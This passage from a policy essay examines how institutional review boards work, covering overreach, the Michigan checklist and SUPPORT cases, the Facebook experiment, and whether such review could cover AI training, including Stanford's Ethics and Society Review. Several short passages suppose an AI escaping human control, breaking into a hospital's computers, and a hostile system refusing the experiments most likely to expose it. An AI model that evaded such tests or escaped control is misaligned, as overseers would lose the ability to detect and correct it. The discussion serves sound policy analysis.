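The larger worry is that boards would compete by being lenient. The Institute replies that every board must follow the same federal rules, that failed inspections and a bad reputation would ruin a careless one, and that the government could require accreditation and conduct more spot checks. Those safeguards are weaker than they sound, because OHRP rarely inspects boards and accreditors do little to examine the boards' decisions.

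The proposal would also narrow university officials' veto over studies a board has approved. They could reject an approved study only on grounds such as missing facilities, an unqualified investigator or a conflict with the law. If they thought the study was unethical, they would have to complain to federal regulators, and the study would pause while the regulators considered the complaint. This would put a lot of trust in the chosen board. Letting investigators choose a board would be much safer if they had to pick one before the first review and could not switch after a refusal.

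### HHS's plan to revise the Common Rule

HHS is also considering changes to the Common Rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* gives as examples clearer terminology, more exemptions for certain low-risk research, and more flexible review of trivial changes to a protocol. More flexible review would address a real nuisance, because having a board approve a change such as a corrected telephone number doesn't make anyone safer.

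HHS does not appear to have published a proposed rule yet. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a hostile account, reported on 20 September that the department was still working on one. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), a campaign post of 28 October, still described the changes as plans. Older articles about "proposed changes to the Common Rule" usually concern HHS's 2011 and 2015 proposals, which led to the revision completed in 2017.

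Gill is mainly concerned about HHS's plan to redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure that can make a person's consent less than voluntary. A narrower definition might let researchers offer larger payments to poor patients, or let doctors recruit their own patients more freely. No one can check the department's promise to keep protecting subjects, or its critics' fears, until it publishes the wording.

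Even a generous revision would do little for the heart drug trial. Its risks are too high for an exemption, and the FDA's separate regulations would still apply. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told HHS to align the two sets of rules as far as possible. The FDA proposed changes to do this in 2022 but had not finalized them by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). If HHS relaxes the Common Rule before the FDA acts, the cardiologist may have to keep track of more differences between the two.

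## Overreach into low-risk research

Many universities have made historians seek approval from boards whose rules were written with medical experiments in mind. Interviewing retired steelworkers, for example, doesn't expose them to the physical risks of an untested drug. These historians object more to being reviewed at all than to the delay.

A board overreaches when it uses its power even though the rules do not require it to and the study's participants do not need the protection. A university that sends a privately funded drug trial to its board may be going beyond federal law, but this is not overreach because the review better protects the patients. If regulations require a board to review a harmless study, the regulations are at fault rather than the board.

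### What counts as overreach

The plainest form of overreach is reviewing work that the rules do not cover, such as a biographer's interviews. Still, somebody has to check a researcher's claim that the rules do not apply. A doctor may call a project routine quality improvement when she is giving patients different treatments so that she can publish a comparison.

A board can also demand changes that the rules do not require. In a 2009 study of how skin bacteria spread, Rob Knight rubbed a cotton swab on one person's mouth or skin and then on another's. According to Astral Codex Ten, the board worried that this would give people AIDS, which does not spread through skin contact. The board at Emplify Health-Gundersen had a more sensible worry about a mental health survey. Its members asked what the researchers would do if someone's answers suggested a high risk of self-harm (Kusterbeck, 2025,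 *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*).

Boards have to consider the scientific merit of risky research, because they must weigh a study's risks against the knowledge expected from it, and a trial that can't answer its question endangers patients for nothing. The Gundersen board used this reasoning on a surgical trial of a pain drug. Its reviewers found that earlier studies had tested the drug and seen no significant difference, so the board postponed its vote while the investigator explained what another trial would add. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* notes that people typically consider changes to research design to be outside a board's mission, which is true only of low-risk research. An anonymous survey with a poor sample wastes a few minutes of each person's time, and a board that redesigns it is doing a journal referee's job.

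Boards may pay too little attention to the science where it matters most. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the guidance that 35 non-profit institutions give to board members and applicants for words connected with good trial design. Nearly all of it mentioned study design and the risks of the treatment. Only 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias, such as keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the drug, and 10% mentioned confounders, differences between groups of patients that can look like an effect of the treatment.

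Michael Wilkes, who co-wrote the study, told Kusterbeck that frequently "no one is examining the science" behind a proposed trial. The study can't show that, because it counted words in documents and did not observe reviews. In a more direct test from 1982, summarized by the National Academies, Goldman and Katz sent three protocols with design flaws to boards at major universities. A substantial number of the 22 boards that took part approved the flawed designs. One board's chair replied that judging design was not a board's responsibility.

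Researchers also doubt that boards are competent to make such judgments. In the Michigan survey of the 1970s, 43% of biomedical researchers and 49% of behavioural and social researchers said their board made judgments it was not qualified to make, at least to some extent.

### Oral history

Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, first dealt with a board as a graduate student at Columbia, after winning a federal dissertation grant. Townsend and Schrag (2011), discussing Schrag's book *Ethical Imperialism*, recount that the board was flexible at first, but when he asked it to renew its approval, he had to take medical-ethics training and fill in irrelevant forms. History News Network's *Zachary Schrag* adds that he once had to report the race and age of everyone he interviewed, and that some boards asked oral historians to destroy their tapes. Destroying records can protect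 a patient's privacy, but oral historians record interviews so that later scholars can hear who said what.

Schrag found in the archives that officials had discussed reviewing social science since the mid-1960s and had deliberately included it by the late 1970s. He had expected to find that boards began interfering with history in the 1990s. The officials' legal grounds for including social science were weak. The National Research Act covered "biomedical and behavioral research", but neither the Act nor the commission it created defined "behavioral research", Schrag said in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017). In a footnote to the Belmont Report, the commission also declined to make any policy on social experimentation.

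OHRP did not treat all interviews as research. It had recorded oral histories with members and staff of that commission without sending the project to a board. When asked why, it said the project was not a systematic investigation (American Historical Association, 2007). Schrag interviewed three of the same people for his book and, following OHRP's reasoning, did not ask his university's board for permission.

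The 2018 Requirements settled the point in the historians' favour. Oral history, journalism and biography no longer count as research under the Common Rule when they "focus directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected". The rule therefore doesn't cover a historian recording one steelworker's life, but it still covers an anthropologist who interviews the same man to learn about the customs of steelworkers, even if the two ask identical questions.

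Universities have been slow to stop reviewing oral history. The Oral History Association's *Information about IRBs and Oral History* (2025) says that most institutions still make historians submit a form so that the board can decide whether a project is exempt. Some boards scrutinize graduate theses especially closely. The association itself describes oral history as exempt, but an exempt study is still research under the rule, whereas oral history of this kind is not research and therefore needs no exemption.

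### The Michigan checklist study

From March 2004 to September 2005, intensive care units across Michigan tried out a five-step checklist for inserting large intravenous lines. The steps included washing hands and putting on a sterile gown and gloves. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins led the research with a federal grant. Infections from the lines fell by two-thirds within three months. Gawande (2007), in *A Lifesaving Checklist*, credited the program with saving more than 1,500 lives and nearly $200 million over 18 months.

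The Hopkins board had treated the project as exempt, under a category meant for studies of existing records. After a written complaint, OHRP ruled in July 2007 that the exemption was wrong. The records did not exist when Pronovost applied, and the project changed patients' care to measure the effect. The project therefore needed a board's approval, and both the patients and the hospital staff were subjects whose consent the rules required. By November, Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project until its board approved it.

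Gawande, a surgeon, accused OHRP of shutting down a programme that saved lives. OHRP answered that it had never stopped hospitals from using the checklist, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. Both had a point, because a hospital could order its doctors to wash their hands without permission, but needed permission to give the same order as part of a study of whether it worked.

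In February 2008 OHRP agreed to let the hospitals continue collecting data. Its director said in The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research* that this was not really a reversal. The checklist had become standard practice in Michigan, so the hospitals were no longer experimenting with it, but a new study of the same design would still fall under the rules. OHRP (2008) added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. OHRP had not mentioned this in either of its 2007 letters to Hopkins. Pronovost resubmitted the protocol for expedited review. "We checked a different box, and it was quickly approved," he said in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*.

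That July, OHRP's *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) gave Pronovost a test for later projects. The rules apply to a hospital's programme only if someone there starts, alters or controls it to answer a research question. Otherwise they can apply only to data collection and analysis.

In this case, the Hopkins board was too lenient rather than too strict under the rules as OHRP read them, and those rules covered a study that posed very little danger to patients. OHRP's test also gives hospitals a poor incentive. A hospital needs no review to impose an untested checklist everywhere because its managers like the idea, but it may need a board's approval to introduce the checklist ward by ward to find out whether it helps.

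### SUPPORT and the meaning of low risk

Boards can also misjudge which studies are low-risk, as they did with SUPPORT, the trial of oxygen levels in premature infants. Too much oxygen can blind these babies, while too little may cause brain damage or death. The hospitals normally kept the babies' blood oxygen between 85% and 95%. The trial randomly assigned about 1,300 infants to either 85–89% or 91–95%.

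Because both ranges were within standard care, the template consent form told parents there was "no predictable increase in risk". The University of Alabama at Birmingham's version mentioned that lower oxygen might protect the babies' eyes, but the only risk it listed for this part of the study was skin damage from the sensor.

OHRP's *Determination Letter* (2013) found similar problems in consent documents that 23 boards had approved. In the low-oxygen group, 19.9% of infants died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the high-oxygen group. Among the survivors, 8.6% of the low-oxygen group and 17.9% of the high-oxygen group had severe eye disease.

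OHRP's case did not depend on these results. A doctor treating a baby outside the trial could avoid both ends of the normal range, and one hospital's form said it usually aimed for 88–94%. Joining the trial made a baby more likely to be kept near one end. OHRP objected that the forms had not told parents about the risks. In a second letter, on the HHS website, it said it had never questioned the ethics of the design.

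The investigators, many bioethicists and the editor of the journal that published the results defended the consent forms. According to *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, they argued that nobody could have foreseen extra risks when every treatment was within usual care. OHRP conceded that recent studies had found no difference in deaths within the normal range of oxygen levels. But doctors' worries about low oxygen were a core reason for running the trial, and parents deserved to hear about them. Whitney had made the opposite criticism of the boards, faulting them for requiring consent at all.

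OHRP closed the case in May 2025, twelve years after it suspended action against the university and promised guidance. Its letter cited only a 2014 draft of that guidance, so boards still had no final answer on which risks to disclose when a trial compares two accepted treatments.

### Schneider's and Hamburger's objections

Some critics would abolish the system rather than narrow its scope. Carl Schneider, who had worked with Whitney on the estimate of deaths from delay, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that review does more harm than good. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, he called the system "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". Schneider thinks good regulators are accountable and have a manageable workload. He believes boards answer to nobody and have taken on more research, in more detail, than they can review responsibly.

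In a 2018 lecture, Schneider described a study of vitamin A for newborns in intensive care at several hospitals. One board refused it because it considered the benefits already proven, and another because it thought doctors knew too little about the effects. The doctors could still give the vitamin or withhold it, but they needed approval to compare the results.

The economist Chris Blattman thought many of these points were good, but said Schneider went "much too far" in denying there is good evidence that boards protect subjects. Schneider is close to right about the evidence, but a lack of evidence that boards help does not show that they do more harm than good. Schneider's argument is most persuasive for low-risk research, where a board can prevent little harm but the researcher still has to do the paperwork.

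In *The New Censorship* (2004), Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia, objects to boards on constitutional grounds, comparing them to the licensers who once decided what English printers could publish. In his view, the First Amendment allows the government to punish some harmful speech afterwards, but not to require a licence before anyone speaks. A board's consent is such a licence when researchers need it to ask questions and publish the answers, and he argues that it remains unconstitutional when universities issue it as a condition of federal grants.

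This argument is strong for interviews, because a journalist could ask the same person the same questions without permission, but weak for the heart drug trial, because giving someone a drug is not speech. Punishment afterwards can also be a weak substitute for review. Families of infants in SUPPORT sued, and a federal judge dismissed their case in 2015 without ruling on whether the consent forms were adequate. Stephen Latham explains in The Hastings Center's *The SUPPORT Study Case* that the families had to show that the trial had probably caused a particular baby's injury. Many courts take this to mean that the trial must have more than doubled the risk of that injury, so researchers could nearly double a risk without telling parents and still win in court.

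### What defenders of review reply

One reply is that researchers underrate nonphysical risks. Kusterbeck describes a study of sudden infant death that would put cameras on cribs. Board members asked whether AI could identify the people in the recordings, whether courts could use the footage in child abuse cases, and whether visiting nannies had to consent. They deferred the study until legal and privacy experts could advise them. But investigators in the Michigan survey reported no harm in the projects they had considered risk-free, which suggests that researchers can often recognize a harmless study.

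Defenders also argue that review protects public trust. The Zurich committee judged the risks of the Reddit experiment to be minimal, but many people were angry to learn that bots had deceived them. A few such cases could make the public less willing to take part in any research, though it is hard to say by how much.

The strongest reply appeals to consent, because it does not depend on harm. Using people in an experiment without their knowledge can wrong them even if nothing bad happens. OHRP made the related point about SUPPORT that doctors must do what they think best for each patient, and that society excuses researchers from this duty on the understanding that they tell participants what taking part may change. But this is an argument for asking permission, which a researcher can do without a committee. The Oral History Association's principles call for consent whether or not a board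 is involved.

### Why boards' scope tends to grow

The fear of blame that slows boards down also widens their scope, because officials rarely face a penalty for reviewing a study unnecessarily. Susan Rose, who ran the University of Southern California's research protection office, says in *Mission Creep* that institutions have "overreacted out of fear of missing something". She adds that the definitions of research and human subjects are so general that they can cover almost anything. According to *IRB "Mission Creep"*, a University of Illinois paper found that low-risk research was overloading boards.

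Fear of losing federal money also pushes institutions to review low-risk research. After OHRP's ruling on the checklist study, Hopkins promised to audit its other quality improvement proposals that sought federal funds. It would not accept an application for exempt status for any proposal that had neither been reviewed by a board nor properly exempted.

Many universities also ticked a box on their assurance to the government, promising to apply the Common Rule to all their research, whoever paid for it. Others were stricter than the rule. National Academies staff checked the websites of 47 research universities around the end of 2002 and found that 9% allowed no exemptions and three-quarters required review of undergraduates' research.

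The scope of review can also grow through good arguments. *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency* proposes that boards withhold approval by default until researchers have enough money to finish, since an abandoned trial puts patients at risk for little gain. That is reasonable for a drug trial, but each sensible addition gives boards another thing to check, and a cautious board may check it for surveys too.

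### How far the 2018 exemptions reversed this

The revised Common Rule excluded oral history, eliminated the box, and exempted brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree in advance, such as asking them to solve puzzles in a noisy room. In *NPRM Freedom for Historians If They Can Keep It*, Schrag (2015) had urged regulators not to attach a condition about psychological risk to the oral history exclusion, and they attached none. He had pointed to a list of "psychological harms" that included boredom and annoyance, which an alarmist official could find in any interview.

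The revision did less about who decides whether a study is exempt. Schrag wanted researchers to make that decision themselves, but OHRP still advises institutions to give it to someone else. Universities may also keep stricter rules than the federal ones. In 2011 HHS considered requiring every institution to offer an appeal, but the final rule left this out. Schrag's *Vexed Again* (2019) concludes that the revision brought some wins for social science but did not solve the problems that had prompted it. HHS's planned further exemptions could have the same weakness if universities keep requiring a form for each exemption.

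### Writing a rule that is harder to stretch

Whether the Common Rule applies depends on a project's purpose, so two people can do the same thing and only one of them needs approval. A rule for AI training runs could instead depend on something engineers can estimate before they start, such as the amount of computation. Such a rule would be easy to apply and hard to interpret broadly, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with little computation.

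An exemption saves little work if people must ask the board for permission to use it. A rule could let them declare the exemption themselves in a short notice, with penalties for false declarations. Some would make mistakes, as the Hopkins board did with the checklist, so an inspector should check a sample of the notices. The rule should not exempt everything that counts as standard practice, because standard practice can include choices with very different risks, as it did in SUPPORT.

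A right to contest a board's jurisdiction would help with the remaining disputes. A separate body would decide, by a fixed deadline, only whether the rule covers a project. It could not approve covered projects, so the board would keep its veto. It should also publish its reasons. In 1973 the panel that investigated the Tuskegee study recommended publishing important board decisions so that policy could develop case by case, like the common law. Regulators did not follow that advice, as Townsend and Schrag note. With such a body, Pronovost could have asked in 2003 whether the checklist study needed a board's approval, instead of finding out in 2007.

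## Whom the review protects, and why AI training falls outside it

The Common Rule can cover a harmless interview with a steelworker but not the training of even the most powerful AI model. A company that uses its own money to train a chatbot on web text usually has no human subjects, no federal grant and no product in an FDA trial.

If a university trained the same model with a federal grant, the project would still have no human subjects and would need no board approval. The Common Rule lets a department head apply some or all of its requirements to research that the department funds or regulates, even when the rule would not otherwise apply. An agency could therefore require board review of training it funds, but the board would be applying criteria about risks to subjects to a project that has no subjects.

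### AI work that does involve human subjects

Published text is generally not private information in the legal sense. The term covers behaviour that a person reasonably expects nobody to observe or record, and information, such as a medical record, that a person gives for a specific purpose and reasonably expects to stay private. Pretraining on news articles and public forum posts therefore involves no human subjects, even though the text is full of people's names and opinions.

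A hospital that used a federal grant to train a diagnostic model on named patients' records would be doing research on human subjects. It could often avoid full review by removing the names, or by using an exemption for health records that federal privacy rules already protect. Removing names works only if nobody can readily tell who the patients are, and better software for matching records makes that harder to guarantee. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to reconsider at least every four years what counts as identifiable.

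Developers also pay people to label data and rate a model's answers. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) describes a dispute over whether these annotators are research participants. The Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes them from human subjects in its responsible research checklist, while other researchers call their contribution "participation as work" and think it creates ethical duties towards them.

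Under the Common Rule, a human subject is someone "about whom" an investigator obtains information. An annotator who labels a photograph as showing a cat gives the developer information about the photograph. If the developer studies how annotators' politics affect their ratings, it is collecting information about the annotators, so they become human subjects. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers falls in between, because the choice reveals the annotator's taste but the developer wants it only to train the model. McKee favours counting annotators as participants to give them more protection, since some have to review disturbing material.

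Even when AI researchers collect data from people, many do not report ethics review. McKee had a language model read the papers published at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. About 9% had collected original data from people. Of those, 26% reported independent ethical review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI), and 18% reported obtaining consent. Some researchers may have had a review and not mentioned it.

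A company's experiments on its users fit the definition more clearly, because the definition includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. Suppose a developer gives half its users a more flattering chatbot to find out whether flattery makes people in general more dependent on AI. Those users are human subjects, but the company doesn't need a board's approval if it pays for the study itself.

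A developer might also want to know whether its model helps beginners do laboratory biology. It could recruit 150 people, give half the model and the other half only a search engine, and record how far each person gets. A university running this study with federal money would normally need a board's approval. The board would consider the risk of laboratory accidents, consent and the privacy of the participants' results. It would have no say over whether the developer trained or released the model.

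### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Facebook experimented on 689,003 people who used its site in English, to test whether they would pick up emotions from their friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory had been Hancock's graduate student there during the experiment.

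For one week, software hid some posts from each person's News Feed, the selection of friends' posts that Facebook shows its users. One group saw fewer posts containing a positive word, and another saw fewer containing a negative word. Each time a user viewed the feed, the software had a 10% to 90% chance of hiding each such post, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, for which the software hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers needed two control groups because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one.

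People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. The pattern reversed for people who saw fewer negative posts. These effects were tiny, but an average over about 155,000 people per group can't rule out a larger effect on someone who was already depressed.

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly objected that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the study. The researchers had written that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy constituted informed consent. But accepting a general policy at sign-up gave users no way to learn about this study or decline it.

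Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects the conflicting explanations. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never the data, so he was not directly engaged in human research. But the published article credited all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, who edited the article for the journal, said the authors had told her that Cornell's board had approved the study because it used a "pre-existing dataset". Cornell's reasoning is hard to accept if its researchers helped design the experiment, since the design determined what would happen to the users.

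Law professor James Grimmelmann, who writes The Laboratorium, and a colleague, Leslie Meltzer Henry, asked the journal to retract the article, OHRP to investigate Cornell's reasoning, and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Facebook for possible deceptive and unfair trade practices (*Three Letters About the Facebook Study*, The Laboratorium, 2014). Grimmelmann then learned that Cornell had "unchecked the box" on its assurance to the government, meaning it had promised to apply the Common Rule only to federally funded research. That weakened the case for OHRP's authority over the study, however poor the board's reasoning was.

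The journal did not retract the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma (2014) wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, but expressed concern that its practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Following the Common Rule was the journal's own policy. A journal can enforce such a policy only by refusing to publish an experiment that has already taken place, and refusal has no effect on a company that never meant to publish.

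A group of ethicists led by Michelle Meyer defended the study in *Nature*. According to the IU McKinney School of Law, they warned that "vitriolic criticism" could discourage valuable research and encourage people to presume that research is dangerous. They had a point, because Facebook was already changing what users saw for business reasons, and a company that fears an outcry can run the same experiments without publishing the results. But this is a better argument against punishing publication than against asking users for consent first. Some technology companies have since set up their own ethics boards to fill the gap in oversight.

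### How Maryland widened the rule

States can also fill part of the gap, because the Common Rule does not displace state laws that give human subjects additional protection. Maryland passed such a law in 2002. *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, as published by FindLaw, requires all research using a human subject to follow the federal regulations, including research that those regulations would not otherwise cover.

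The law also requires boards to give their minutes, with confidential material removed, to anyone who asks. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained in a letter to OHRP that the office could now ask a court to prevent unlawful research. This power matters most against private companies that receive no federal research money, because they cannot be threatened with losing it. However, the state does not seem to have planned much routine inspection. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Human Subject Research* (2002) called the change procedural and forecast no effect on state finances.

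Maryland removed the condition about funding but kept the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject", as FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001* shows. A company in Maryland would therefore have to follow the federal rules in the study of laboratory beginners, even if it paid for the study itself. The same would probably be true of an experiment like Facebook's conducted there. But the company could still train the model without asking a board, because the law still covers only research on human subjects. A state that wanted to cover training runs would have to define the danger differently.

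### Harm to people outside the study

If a new law required IRBs to review training runs, the boards' existing criteria would be a poor guide. Under section 46.111(a)(2), a board weighing a study's risks and benefits should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

This exclusion is useful in ordinary research. Without it, board members who opposed stricter pollution laws could reject a study that might show a factory's waste is making its neighbours ill, by counting such laws among the study's risks. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* cites the clause to argue similarly that a state health department should have only a limited role in reviewing studies whose findings might require the department to act.

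The exclusion would keep a board from considering much of what people fear about advanced AI, such as criminals using a model to make weapons, or later systems built with the same methods escaping human control. It would also bias the board's comparison of risks and benefits, because members could count the importance of knowledge that might lead to new medicines but not the harm that others might do by applying the same knowledge.

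Some dangers of AI are more immediate. If a model broke into a hospital's computers during training, the research would directly cause the harm, much as it would if a virus escaped from a vaccine trial, so the exclusion would not apply. But the hospital's patients would not be subjects of the research, and section 46.111 requires boards to minimize only the risks to subjects.

In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, urged boards to consider people in this position anyway. They include relatives who might catch a virus used in gene therapy, and the sexual partner of someone testing a new contraceptive. The committee noted that the government had compensated the infected partners and children of men in the Tuskegee study. To keep boards from taking on too much, it recommended that they examine such risks only when they are more than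 minimal, and consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is and how directly the research would cause it.

A board can follow this advice only when it is already reviewing a study with human subjects. SACHRP acknowledged that research may escape review if nobody can trace its data to individuals, even when its findings harm a whole community. It left that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others. Training on public text escapes review in much the same way.

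Reviewers of dangerous gain-of-function research do have to consider harm to society. In May 2025, an executive order required the US government to suspend such research until it had a new policy. The term covers work on pathogens or toxins that seeks any of seven listed outcomes and "could cause significant societal consequences". According to *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, laboratory safety committees knew how to recognize the listed outcomes, but earlier policies on institutional oversight had not included the test of societal consequences. Reviewers of AI training would need a similar test and would have even less experience applying it.

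### Consent and the weighing of risk

Each patient in the heart drug trial can read the consent form and say no. The people an advanced AI model might harm could include almost everyone alive and people not yet born. A developer can't ask them all, and if each had a patient's right to refuse, a single objection would stop the training run.

*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) examines the same problem in medicine. Some trials deliberately infect volunteers, who might then infect their neighbours. US rules set no specific limit on the risk to those neighbours and do not require their consent. Steel argues that people cannot have a general right to veto every risk that others impose on them. Driving slightly endangers pedestrians, while staying at home slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour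 could each veto these risks, a person could be barred from both driving and staying at home.

That is convincing for the small risks of ordinary life, but it does not show that anyone may impose large ones. A report that Steel quotes on proposed Zika infection trials would allow them only if the risk to outsiders was "near-zero", because outsiders generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. This reasoning applies equally well to AI, but a developer would have to show that the risk was near zero before there was a model to test.

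The lack of consent also makes it harder to weigh risks against benefits. A heart patient may accept a dangerous drug because it might help her, and the board can consider that possible benefit. With a training run, the company's shareholders might receive much of the benefit while people who never use the model bear part of the risk.

Boards also judge whether a risk is minimal by comparing it with the risks of daily life, which would be misleading for AI training. Suppose a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk would be about the same as an American's risk of dying in an accident on an ordinary day, so a board might call it minimal. But the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 8,000, and if the disaster happened, nobody would be left to recover from it. Reviewers would have to add up the risk across everyone.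 They would also need some way to estimate the probability, because they could not rely on side effects in earlier trials, as a board does for a drug.

### Who could speak for the people affected

Since the people at risk cannot each decide, someone would have to decide for them. Steel thinks democratic governments already do this for medical research. On this view, researchers who obey the laws of a legitimate state have the community's permission. Consulting the public further may improve that permission, but they don't need to do so to obtain it.

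By the same reasoning, an AI developer in a democracy would have permission for any training run the law allows. But Steel's argument relies on medical research having detailed rules that officials enforce and elected governments can change. If legislators have never considered a danger, the absence of a law against it is weak evidence that the public accepts it. National governments also have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries.

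Emergency medicine offers a more modest model. When researchers test emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent, US rules require them to consult the community first, but not to follow its wishes. An AI developer could hold similar advisory consultations. A board with power to bind the developer would need authority from a legislature, or from a treaty if it were to speak for several countries. The single outside member that the Common Rule requires would not make a company's board representative of everyone its models might harm.

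### A board to protect AI systems

A different proposal would have a board protect the AI systems in experiments, in case they have interests that matter morally. The Common Rule doesn't cover them because it protects only living human beings. If an AI system can suffer, researchers might wrong it by deceiving it or manipulating its internal states. They could reduce the harm by letting it refuse a small share of experiments, monitoring it for signs of distress, and telling it afterwards that a frightening scenario was invented. The proposal also aims to give future AI systems with hostile goals some reason to trust people who offer them a deal.

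Under the proposal, the board's approval need not be mandatory, and an internal policy at AI companies would be acceptable. Giving AI systems an unlimited right to refuse experiments would be dangerous. Safety researchers sometimes have to mislead a model to learn how it behaves when it does not know it is being tested, and a hostile system could refuse the experiments most likely to expose it. The board would review only experiments, so a developer could still train and release a model without consulting the board.

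## Ethics boards for AI research and products

IRBs are not allowed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so universities and companies that wanted AI's effects on society reviewed had to set up other boards. Few of these boards have legal authority. Their power depends on what they can withhold, such as a grant, a place at a conference or permission to launch a product.

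### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University began its Ethics and Society Review in 2020. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) releases AI grants only after applicants complete the review. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain that they tied the review to grants because most AI research at Stanford needs no IRB approval, but researchers there often seek funding.

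Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. For each risk, they propose a principle that researchers in their field should follow and explain how their own design follows it. The organizers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

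HAI sends the review panel only the proposals it would like to fund. The panelists are mostly Stanford professors, from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history. Two of them read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from a different one. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, which the researchers receive without the panelists' names. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants for a reply. It expects applicants to take reasonable steps against the risks they can foresee, but not to remove every risk.

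One team proposed a way to sense stress in people at work. The researchers recognized that oppressive employers could use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would protect workers. The researchers answered with details about data security and didn't address what might happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised that every paper from the project would explain the system's privacy protections and why they mattered. The panel then recommended funding. An employer could still buy a version without those protections, because the panel had influence over the research but not over later products.

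In its first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the seed grants (29%), and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share may be below half. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if required.

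In interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects, four could name a concrete change that came from the review. One engineer's team was thinking of turning a study of well-being in buildings into a study of how to protect privacy. Another researcher changed how the project worked with local experts. Six others expected the review to affect their projects but were at too early a stage to say how, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data, which is a good reason to review projects early.

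Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. They had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and some people had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The results show that researchers will tolerate such a review and that it sometimes changes their plans. As with IRBs, nobody has measured whether these reviews prevent harm.

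### Whether Stanford's panel has a veto

Researchers must complete Stanford's review to get their grants, but they don't strictly need the panel's approval. The panel can hold up a grant and recommend that HAI refuse it, but HAI makes the final decision. According to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which instructs applicants, HAI's executive leaders make the decision when the researchers and the panel cannot agree. The first year did not test this arrangement, because the panel ended up supporting every proposal.

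A researcher who loses the grant may still do the same project with other funding. Bernstein and colleagues give this answer to the worry that the review threatens academic freedom. The answer is fair, but it also means the panel cannot stop a dangerous project that has another source of funds.

Eleven of the 16 interviewees thought, to varying degrees, that Stanford's panel should be able to reject especially troubling proposals. Five of them wanted this only after the researchers had been given a proper chance to respond. Engineers were more doubtful, and one argued that worrying consequences could make a question more important to study. A medical researcher objected that the panel had a weaker claim to decide what received funding because, unlike an IRB, it would not get into serious trouble for approving too many harmful experiments. At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects.

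The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). In one project, researchers wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realized that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. They first offered to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel pressed for more, so the researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back for help to the panel, which began developing guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

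The requirement was still in force in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and listed the panel's recommendations among its seven selection criteria. A project can therefore miss out on a grant because of a bad review, although HAI chooses the winners. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel has also received requests to review projects outside the grant process, so some people evidently find its advice useful even when no funding depends on it.

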